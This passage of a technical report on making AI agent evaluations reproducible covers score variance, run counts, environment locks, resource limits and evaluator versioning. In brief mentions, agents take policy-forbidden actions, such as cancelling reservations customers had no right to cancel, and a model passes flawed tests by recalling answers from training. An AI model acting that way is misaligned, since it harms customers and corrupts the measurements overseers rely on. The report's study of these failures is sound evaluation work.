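Temperature 0 can also change what an evaluation measures. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. If the retailer's customers will use the agent at temperature 1.0, a test at temperature 0 doesn't measure the agent they will use.

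### What deterministic inference costs

A team that serves an open-weight model itself can remove the effect of batching by using batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab proposed them in 2025, and the serving engines vLLM and SGLang have adopted the idea.

These kernels are slower because they can't divide the work in whichever way is quickest. Gond and colleagues measured 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed dropped to about 415. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74%.

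Newer methods try to reduce the overhead. LLM-42 generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks and rolls back wherever the two results disagree. More than half of the requests needed no rollback. *MarginGate* (2026) recomputes only tokens whose leading candidates have close scores, since rounding is unlikely to change the other tokens.

CoRun instead processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so the standard kernels always divide the work in the same way. It also ties the random draws to each request, so a seed also works at temperatures above 0. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. The method suits evaluations, where many runs keep the batch full. With only one active request, it became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the fixed batch size exceeded 64.

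Zhao and colleagues support their claim of determinism with a proof and a fairly small test of 32 prompts on each of three models, with at most eight tokens of output. An agent may write thousands of tokens in a run, so a test with longer outputs would be reassuring. Their guarantee holds only for the same hardware, software versions, numerical precision and division of the model among GPUs, so a package that relies on deterministic inference should list all of these.

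Some agents can be fully repeatable, as the identical runs on Agent Security Bench show. That benchmark simulates its tools, and the researchers controlled the model server. The retailer can't do the same with model X, because only the provider can choose how to batch the requests.

### How much scores vary

A team can measure the remaining variation by repeating the evaluation. Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on 500 bugs, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table shows the standard deviation of each combination's ten scores in percentage points, which is roughly how far a typical run falls from the average.

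| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Their abstract mentions standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is true of three of the six set-ups. Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six and seems to have increased it in four, though with ten runs each, none of these increases is convincing by itself.

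The number of tasks has a large influence on these figures. If task $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and the runs are independent, the variance of one run's score on $N$ tasks is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

Tasks that always succeed or always fail add no variation between runs. For a given mix of tasks, the standard deviation of the score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks therefore corresponds to about 3.1 points on the retailer's 120 tasks, if their outcomes vary as much from run to run.

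Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort with five seeds on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and report a score of 90.8 ± 1.8%, which they describe as stable. That spread equals the largest one in the table above, but it is small for only 50 tasks. By the formula, a spread of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become 4.7 points on 50. The spread is probably smaller here because the agent succeeds at most of these tasks every time. Still, it is too wide to separate Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 91.6% on the same tasks.

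An evaluation with a single task can't average over tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents a working program that predicts late flights and asked them to improve it. They scored each resulting program by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In the main study, they ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The median pairing's run-to-run standard deviation was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

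Retraining the same delivered program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agent, the model and the service behind it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka disclose that their seed numbers are only labels, which no code reads, and that they don't know which build of the model the provider served. The variation they measured therefore includes the effects of any changes the provider made during the study. This is reasonable for their purpose, because a team using a hosted model will experience the same changes.

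### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team runs two systems $n$ times each, and both have a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

By the usual 5% standard, the team accepts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference will itself vary around the true one, $\delta$. For it to pass the threshold 80% of the time, $\delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

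$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of runs per system:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma$ = 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs (8.8 rounded up), and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. The last column below applies the formula to the retailer, using the estimate of 3.1 points from above.

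| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 | σ = 3.1 (retailer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 147 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 37 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Repeating runs to confirm a small difference can be expensive. To confirm a one-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, a team would need 36 runs of 500 tasks for each of two systems, or 36,000 trajectories. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that confirming the differences between their agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Replacing the model with a larger one raised the AUC by 0.0091, a difference that about 22 runs of each would be enough to confirm. With only a single run of each, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

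The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, which it rarely is. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, and the number of runs needed for a 2-point gain could be from 5 to 30. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which fitted 11 of the 12 set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. It accounts only for variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, so thirty-six runs on 120 complaints give a precise estimate of how well the agent handles those complaints but not of how well it would handle others.

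The retailer can use the same reasoning to set a tolerance for a fresh rerun. Its average over five runs of 120 tasks has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A second result of 70% instead of 72% is therefore well within chance, and only a gap of more than about 3.8 points would suggest that something had changed. An outsider who can rerun only the 90 public tasks should compare the result with the published score for those tasks and allow a difference of about 4.4 points. A real decline of three points could easily go unnoticed, but more runs on both sides would narrow the tolerances.

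### What to record

If nobody can replay a run exactly, its record has to let others judge how typical it was. The retailer could store an entry like this one, with invented values, for each of its five passes through the task list:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 3 of 5 |
| Start and end | 5 June 2026, 09:10 to 11:42 UTC |
| Task order | Shuffled with seed 203, list attached |
| Tasks running at once | 8 |
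| World seed | 11 |
| PYTHONHASHSEED | 3, set before launch |
| Model seed | Not exposed |
| Judge seed | Not exposed |
| Result | 85 of 120 passed, verdicts attached |

The package should contain all five entries, including those for runs that crashed or scored badly, because a package with only the best run hides the variation between runs. If the agent can call several tools at once, the trajectory should also show the order in which the results reached the model.

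It should also give the verdict for each task in each run, so that readers can calculate more than the average. Suppose the agent resolves the complaint about the shoes in three of five runs. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, both succeed in three pairs and at least one succeeds in nine. Averaged over all tasks, the first proportion shows how consistent the agent is and the second shows how much a retry would help. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved an average of 34.4% of bugs in a single attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. A retailer that promises its customers reliable refunds should care most about the share of tasks the agent solves every time.

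Next to the average, the retailer should publish the number of runs, the standard deviation, and the lowest and highest scores. It also needs to state whether any "±" figure is a standard deviation or a standard error. With five runs, the standard error of the average is less than half the standard deviation, so the same results could be reported as "72 ± 1.4%" using the standard error or "72 ± 3.1%" using the standard deviation.

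## Locking the environment

Repeated runs measure chance variation only if the agent's surroundings stay the same. The retailer made its five passes within a week, so little had time to change. An outsider who reruns the agent a year later may have newer software packages, less memory or a mock shop in which the refund deadline has passed, and any of these can move the score. An environment lock is a record that fixes the software, data, services and resources in which the agent acted. The retailer's might look like this, again with invented entries:

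| Layer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Container image | Digest sha256:9f2c…, copy attached |
| Packages | Lockfile with 84 packages, each with version and hash |
| Package source | Stored copy of all 84 files |
| Mock shop's code | Commit 4be17d… |
| Database | One file per world seed, with hash, reloaded before every task |
| Clock | The shop's date is always 5 June 2026 |
| Network | Model provider's API only |
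| Processor and memory | 2 CPUs and 4 GB guaranteed, hard limit at 12 GB |
| Time limit | 30 minutes per run |
| Host | Versions of the operating system kernel and container engine |

### Images, packages and code

A container starts from an image, a stored snapshot of files that includes the programs and libraries. An image's tag, such as "latest", is like a model alias because its owner can move it to a different image, whereas a digest is a hash of the image's contents. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used the images for 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In August 2026, the maintainers uploaded new images for all 200 tasks under the tag "latest". A package that gave only this tag would now lead outsiders to the new images.

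A digest identifies an image but doesn't keep it available. If the registry deletes the image, outsiders need a copy from somewhere else, and copies are large. The 235 images that Ding and colleagues downloaded for one of their two studies took up about 352 GB compressed.

The alternative is to rebuild the image from its Dockerfile, which lists the steps for making it. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, distinguish three degrees of success: the new image matches the old one bit for bit, it contains the same components at the same versions, or the build merely finishes without an error. Their example Dockerfile starts from a tagged base image and installs the packages listed in a separate file. If that file doesn't specify versions, a build next year can finish normally but produce an image with different software.

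A lockfile records the exact version of every package in an environment, including those that other packages need. When no lockfile exists, a team can reconstruct one from the project's snapshot date. For its bug-finding benchmark, *PROBE* (2026) has a coding agent list every package in a project's environment and replace any version released after the snapshot date with the last one released before it.

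A package mirror, a substitute for the public package index, can automatically make an installer select the versions it would have selected on a chosen day. *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita et al., 2026) did this with a filter between the installer and Python's package index that hides everything released after that day. Among code repositories whose tests passed with the packages available at the time of their last change, 36.8% failed at least one test with those available on 31 July 2025. The filter can't supply a package that its owner has since deleted, so storing a copy of the files is safer.

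Pinning also preserves mistakes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, lists repairs to the benchmarks used to test them. The image for one SWE-bench Verified task pinned a packaging tool at version 68.0.0, which printed a warning that made the grader reject the run. Pinning version 58.0.0 instead solved the problem.

A commit hash identifies one state of a repository, but the copy in the image may also contain later commits. In a bug-fixing task, one of those commits is probably the fix. The Laguna team therefore deleted all later history from the images for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

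A container image does not include the kernel, the core of the operating system, because containers share the kernel of the machine they run on. One of the Laguna team's tasks failed every time because the host's kernel reported a dropped connection differently from what a test expected. Nobody could have found this mismatch from the image alone, so the lock should describe the host too.

### Data, clock and network

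The retailer has to reload the shop's database before every run. Otherwise, the shoe refund from run 1 would still be in the database in run 2, and an agent that correctly found nothing left to refund might fail. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark with 20 self-hosted web applications, starts each task in its own container with prepared data. Saving the state at the end of a run is also useful. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, has copied the agent's output files, including database snapshots, into a separate container for grading, so the maintainers can grade old runs again after they correct a test.

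The date of a run can silently change the right answer. Suppose the customer bought the shoes on 10 May and the shop gives refunds for 30 days. On 5 June the agent should give a refund. In a rerun on 20 June, 41 days after the purchase, it should refuse, but the old rubric would mark the refusal as a failure. The retailer can keep the shop's date fixed or set all order dates relative to the day of the run, but it should leave the computer's clock alone, because a machine set to June 2026 would reject a security certificate that the model's provider obtained in 2027. *WebPageBench* (2026), which tests web agents, automatically repairs tasks that depend on the time.

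The network policy states which addresses the agent and the evaluator may reach. A pinned image offers little protection if programs inside it download things during the run. Version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench used pinned images, yet outside dependencies had changed in nine of its 89 tasks, according to the release note for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by the lead of the 2.1 release, puts the number at 12.

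Cutting the agent off from the internet would make the test more repeatable but less like real work. Terminal-Bench 3.0 keeps the internet open and tells agents not to look for solutions to the task, an instruction its makers call "surprisingly effective". The grading program has less need for a connection. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an account by a contributor to the benchmark, one check on new tasks is that this program can't fetch anything during a trial.

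Some benchmarks partly restrict internet access, blocking sites that host code but leaving package services open. This leaves a gap. Ding and colleagues cite a report of agents that used a package service to retrieve code from GitHub. A reproducibility package should list the permitted addresses, because "restricted internet" could describe any of these policies.

### Websites and outside services

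Many agents need websites or services that the evaluating team doesn't control. The team can record the responses from these sites and services, build local copies, or use the live versions and note the date.

A recording stores each request with its reply and returns the same reply when the request comes again. This is well suited to replaying a finished trajectory, but a fresh rerun will soon make requests that were never recorded. If the original agent searched for "double payment" and the new one searches for "duplicate charge", the recording has no reply to return. The runner must then report an error or contact the live service, and either changes the task. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by showing the agent a stored page and asking only for the next action. *WebPageBench* objects that this scores the path instead of the outcome, so an agent that solves the task another way gets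 no credit.

With a local copy, the agent can take any path and the team can reset everything afterwards. But a copy is less realistic than the live site, because it has only the pages and functions that its builders included and doesn't change as the real site does. Copies also take work to build, so they cover few sites. *WebArena-Pro* has 20 applications, whereas benchmarks on the live web reach hundreds of sites. *WebForge* (2026) argues that no existing benchmark combines realism, reproducibility and large scale.

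Testing agents on live websites is realistic but not repeatable. *WebForge* cites a study in which 12% of a sample of web tasks had expired within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that changes to a site's data can make the stored answer wrong, and that CAPTCHAs interfere with the tests. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) requires systems to load the live page but asks only for facts that should remain true. This helps keep the stored answers correct, though a page redesign may still make the facts easier or harder to find.

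A service can change while its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, seven tools consistently behaved differently than they had on the first day, although every server still reported its original version. A team that uses live services should therefore save the replies its agent receives, with timestamps. Outsiders can't rerun the agent on those replies, but they can use them to check whether the service has since changed.

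### Guaranteed resources and hard limits

Container software has two settings each for processor time and memory. The guaranteed allocation is what the machine reserves for the container, and the hard limit is the most the container may use. The software kills a container that exceeds its memory limit. A container with 4 GB guaranteed and a 12 GB limit can briefly use 6 GB while it installs a package. If both settings are 4 GB, the same installation ends the run.

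Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with each task's recommended processor power and memory set as both the guaranteed amount and the limit. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, and the scores did not match the official leaderboard, whose hosting service let tasks briefly exceed their allocation.

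Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to 3 times the specification | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points above baseline |

Up to three times the specification, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the success rate hardly moved because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from approaches that need a lot of memory. In a task on statistical networks, some models begin by installing a large set of data science packages,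 which runs out of memory under tight limits before the agent has written any code, while other models write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory.

The effect depends on the tasks. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems, each run ten times. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model's API slowed down under heavy traffic, but did not measure this.

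Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guarantee and the limit, and set them so that scores at the two differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guarantee met this condition. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until teams document and match their configurations. The Laguna team gave every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task 32 CPUs, 48 GB of memory and three hours. This is a reasonable way to avoid crashes, and the team published the figures, but the resulting score isn't directly comparable with one from a run under the benchmark's own limits.

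### Time limits and Terminal-Bench 4.0

A time limit rewards speed, and the score doesn't show how much. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus-2. Codex scored about 20 points higher with the standard time limits, but the gap closed when runs were allowed up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had therefore scored lower mostly because it was slower, not because it was less capable. Across the agents they studied, more than half of the failed runs ended because time ran out.

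The contributors who wrote the tasks for version 2.0 set resource limits based on their own usage, and eight tasks turned out to have too little. In version 2.1, the maintainers raised the tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. This minimum is modest because an agent also needs resources to explore and to try approaches, some of which it will discard.

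To determine what resources agents need, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 4.0, released by late August 2026, followed Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. According to Terminal-Bench, every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Snorkel AI says the update also raised CPU and memory allowances and pinned both the base images and the finished images.

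Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time occasionally, so a time limit that is generous for one model may constrain another. The maintainers also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, so a higher score than on 3.0 could have several causes. They gave the update a new major version number because, by their rules, a change in the agent's resources requires rerunning the agents.

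### When a lock rejects correct solutions

A team that cuts off the evaluator's network access has to supply everything the tests need in advance. If the team stores only what the reference solution uses, the tests can't run when an agent solves the task with something else. Ding and colleagues examined this risk in the first of their two studies.

The researchers used SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent submits a patch (a change to a program's code) and the evaluator runs the program's tests. Some tasks in the programming language Go download modules (Go's packages) during testing. The benchmark's first version has an option that blocks the network. Before collecting the main data, the researchers registered the question of whether the evaluator, with this option on, would reject at least 3% of the patches that the official evaluation had accepted.

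Each patch ran three times in each of three set-ups. The baseline had a local store of the modules that the patch requested, to imitate an evaluator with internet access. The restricted set-up blocked the network. The restored set-up also blocked the network but supplied the patch's own modules. A rejection counted only if the patch failed all three restricted runs and passed all three restored ones, and the logs showed a network error. The reference solution also had to pass under the restriction, since otherwise the restriction had broken the task for everyone.

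Of 281 patches that met the conditions, none lost its verdict. But 222 of them were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, for which the three set-ups were identical. Only the 59 Go patches, from 25 tasks, put the option to the test. If each has a probability $p$ of rejection and they are independent, the chance of seeing no rejection is $(1-p)^{59}$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

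$$(1-p)^{59} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/59} \approx 4.95\%.$$

The result therefore doesn't rule out a rejection rate of 3%. At that rate, all 59 patches would pass about one time in six, and it would take 99 patches without a rejection to bring the upper limit below 3%. These figures assume that the patches are independent, but patches for the same task often need the same modules. Counting the 25 tasks instead gives an upper limit of 11.29% for the share of tasks with a rejection.

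An extension to the other 63 Go tasks was inconclusive. Patches on two tasks each failed one restricted run, but one reference solution crashed the same way even in the baseline, which the registered rules did not allow.

The clearest evidence comes from 11 Go tasks that the researchers chose because the reference solution changes the project's list of modules. For these tasks, they reconstructed a stricter design, used in a system for training coding agents, that stores only the modules the reference solution needs. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but six of 15 accepted patches by agents failed every time. All six passed every time once the researchers added the modules those patches used. In one task, patches from three models used a library for comparing version numbers, but in versions the reference solution did not include. The evaluator couldn't obtain those versions,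 so it recorded the same failure as for a wrong patch.

These six cases prove that the problem exists but don't measure how common it is, because the researchers picked tasks where it was likely. They also show that checking a lock with the reference solution is not enough, so a team should replay accepted solutions from several agents under the new lock before relying on it. Supplying each patch's own modules repaired all six cases, though the researchers have not established that wrong patches still fail under this repair. One patch that the official evaluation had rejected passed a single restored run, but its three set-ups were identical, so the cause is more likely an unreliable test than the repair.

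The retailer would make the same mistake with recorded responses if its mock shop answered only the calls that staff made in their own solution. An agent that checked the payment history before looking up the order would then get an error and might never reach the refund.

### Stable decisions and changed verdicts

In their second study, Ding and colleagues asked how well old verdicts hold up in a carefully locked environment. They used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own code and uses SWE-bench Verified to compare the versions. They took 1,929 evaluations of 15 versions and, without rerunning the agent, ran the tests on the stored patches six more times, three with four CPUs and three with a quarter of a CPU.

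Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts across the three runs with four CPUs, and only those two had a different majority verdict with less processing power. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's findings on resources, because the agents had already finished their work and only the tests ran again. In 23 cases (1.2%), however, all six reruns gave a different verdict from the archived one.

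| Cases | Tasks | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Two from Sphinx | The tests fetch a web address, and the replay had no network |
| 7 | One from Astropy | The maintainers had since revised the list of required tests |
| 7 | One from Django | Unknown |

A coauthor then repeated all 11,574 runs on a second machine. The seven Django patches, which had passed all 42 runs on the first machine, failed all 42 on the second, with database errors like those in the archive. The patches, commits and exit codes matched. The Laguna report mentions that required tests for this task, django-10097, can fail even with the reference solution because of problems when Django shuts down its test database. That may be the same fault, but nobody has isolated the cause.

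The researchers also ran newly built images on the second machine, and the majority verdict differed from that of the pinned images in 16 cases, or 0.83%. Some of these cases suggest that locking an environment can make a wrong verdict repeatable. Eight were Astropy patches that had failed every run with the pinned images and passed every run with the new ones. The pinned images contained a different version of the test program and their logs showed errors in the test suite, so the pinned environment may well have been the faulty one.

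None of this changed the main conclusions from the archive. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87. In every comparison, the best version stayed ahead of the runner-up, and the full system stayed ahead of two variants, one without self-improvement and one without open-ended exploration.

The decisions held partly because the margins were wide. For the runner-up to draw level, at least 13 verdicts would have had to change in its favour. The ranking of the variants was more fragile, since seven changes in favour of the variant without self-improvement would have changed which variant came first. The archive had 23 disagreements, but none concerned that variant, and those affecting the best version and the runner-up cancelled out. If the same number of disagreements had fallen elsewhere, the ranking could have been different.

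Rankings are less reliable when agents' scores are close. When Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, the overall order was very similar (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means identical). Still, individual scores changed by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places, though these changes partly reflect repairs to flawed tests.

Some uses depend on each verdict being correct. A stable ranking doesn't help a developer who is studying why a patch failed, or training a model with the verdicts as rewards, if the verdict on that patch is wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used intermediate scores to decide which versions to develop further. Ding and colleagues kept that history fixed, so their replay can't show whether a few different early verdicts would have led the system to a different best agent.

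## Versioning the evaluator

A change in the evaluator can change the score even if the environment stays the same. Release 1.0.0 of tau2-bench, a benchmark that tests customer-service agents in simulated businesses, changed the marking criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, applied the new criteria to 800 stored simulations. The conversations were the same, but 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction. The changes in models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

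A leaderboard that mixes old and new verdicts is therefore comparing results from two different instruments. To prevent this, a package should give the evaluator a version that covers every part that can affect a score:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Tests | Test files, the lists of tests that must pass, the command that runs them |
| Reference answers | The answers, accepted formats, tolerances |
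| Output parser | Its code, and what it does when it finds no result |
| State checks | The queries, the expected final state, the differences they allow |
| Judging model | Everything recorded for the agent's model, plus the full prompt, the rubric and the parts of the trajectory it receives |
| Human graders | Instructions, the evidence they see, each grader's marks, how they settle disagreements |
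| Aggregation | The code, the weights, the denominator |
| Special cases | Rules for timeouts, refusals, cheating and ungraded runs |

The container in which the tests run belongs in the environment lock.

### Tests and reference answers

Each SWE-bench task has one list of tests that fail before the bug is fixed and another of tests that already pass. A patch must pass every test on both lists, so a single bad test can cause a correct patch to fail.

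OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

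The figure of 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed tests are most likely among such tasks. Still, 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. An agent that failed exactly these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Passing a flawed test can also suggest that a model saw the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release history. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious problems in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks too.

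Tests can also be too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and replaced the parser that reads test output. On SWE-bench Verified, it identified 169 patches that had wrongly passed, and 11 of 45 leaderboard positions changed. The top two agents fell from 55% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, had errors on a similar scale. In May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, version 2 corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these are 42% of the original 350. Epoch gave the revision its own version number and a dated changelog, and kept version 1 available.

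Epoch can reuse old runs after a correction if only the reference answer was wrong, by comparing each model's stored answer with the corrected one. If the question was wrong, the model has to try again because it worked on a different problem. The changelog doesn't give separate counts for the two kinds of correction, and outsiders can't work them out because all but 12 of the problems are private.

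Removing problems also changes scores. A model that had solved 20 of the 50 original problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, would go from 40% to 46.5% if it had solved none of the seven removed problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that version 2 shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. Readers need scores for old and new models on the same version to see how much of an increase comes from the models.

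### Judging models

The retailer's evaluator is a judging model, and recording the model's snapshot does not fully identify the evaluator, because its prompt and parser also affect the results. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change of scoring policy by keeping the same model and changing its prompt to tell it to choose the lower score when it is unsure between two. In a pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a program could not extract about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts from free text. The main study required the judges to use a fixed output format.

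Ayyagari then ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on identical chat answers. On one benchmark, verdicts flipped between runs at a rate of 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's flips mostly averaged out, and its leading groups of models were the same in all ten runs. Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times and publishing its flip rate.

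Replacing the judge has larger effects. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral model wrote a specific assessment of each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score. Switching versions replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, depending on the model. Some of this turnover is noise, since scoring again with the same version also changes the selection, but the new version added 12 to 35 percentage points beyond the noise.

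Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on anchors, a fixed set of items that both the old and new judges score. About 200 calls are enough to distinguish three problems. If the new judge is merely stricter or more lenient, the team can calibrate its scores. If it ranks the items differently, the team has to rescore everything or keep the old judge. If it no longer separates good items from bad ones, the team shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang set the test's thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the test needs more trials on other judges. Teams can't assume that newer judges are stricter, because *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it studied altered how severely a judge marked essays, with no consistent direction.

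A judge can be consistent and still miss serious errors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scored 2,160 tau2-bench episodes in several ways. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's check of the final database on only 56.2% of episodes. In 11 episodes, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of these, and a stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

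A simple rule that compared whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred also caught all 11. This is unsurprising, because the rule had access to the benchmark's answer on whether a change was called for. Still, the result suggests that the retailer should check its database for refunds instead of relying on the judge's reading of the conversation.

Some teams correct for a judge's errors using a sample that humans have graded. Suppose the judge passes a share $s$ of the truly successful runs and fails a share $c$ of the truly unsuccessful ones. If the true success rate is $\pi$, the judge reports

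$$q = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

With $s$ = 0.95 and $c$ = 0.80, the retailer's 72% becomes 69.3%. But the judge's error rates may depend on the agent. If a second agent writes more persuasive messages and the judge catches only 60% of its failures, the same 72% corresponds to a true rate of 58.2%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tests such corrections on web agents outside the graded sample and reports biases from +9.7 to −18.6 points. The graded sample should therefore include runs from every agent in the comparison.

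### Human graders and totals

Human graders need written rules too. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers check every run that the automatic evaluator failed. They give priority to the state of the website, then to screenshots, action results, the final answer and the agent's own notes. They cite the rule and evidence behind each correction, and the researchers keep both the raw and corrected scores. Since the reviewers overturn only failures, the corrected score cannot be lower than the raw one. A package should list which runs the graders reviewed so that readers know about such a bias.

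The aggregation code then turns individual results into a score. A run that passes three of four checks earns 0 points if the rule requires all the checks, 0.75 if it gives partial credit and 1 if it requires half. *Messier* (2026) applied all three rules to stored results from three benchmarks. The scores changed substantially, but the order of the agents hardly did. The rank correlations between requiring all the checks and giving partial credit were 0.975 or higher.

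### Ungraded runs and cheating

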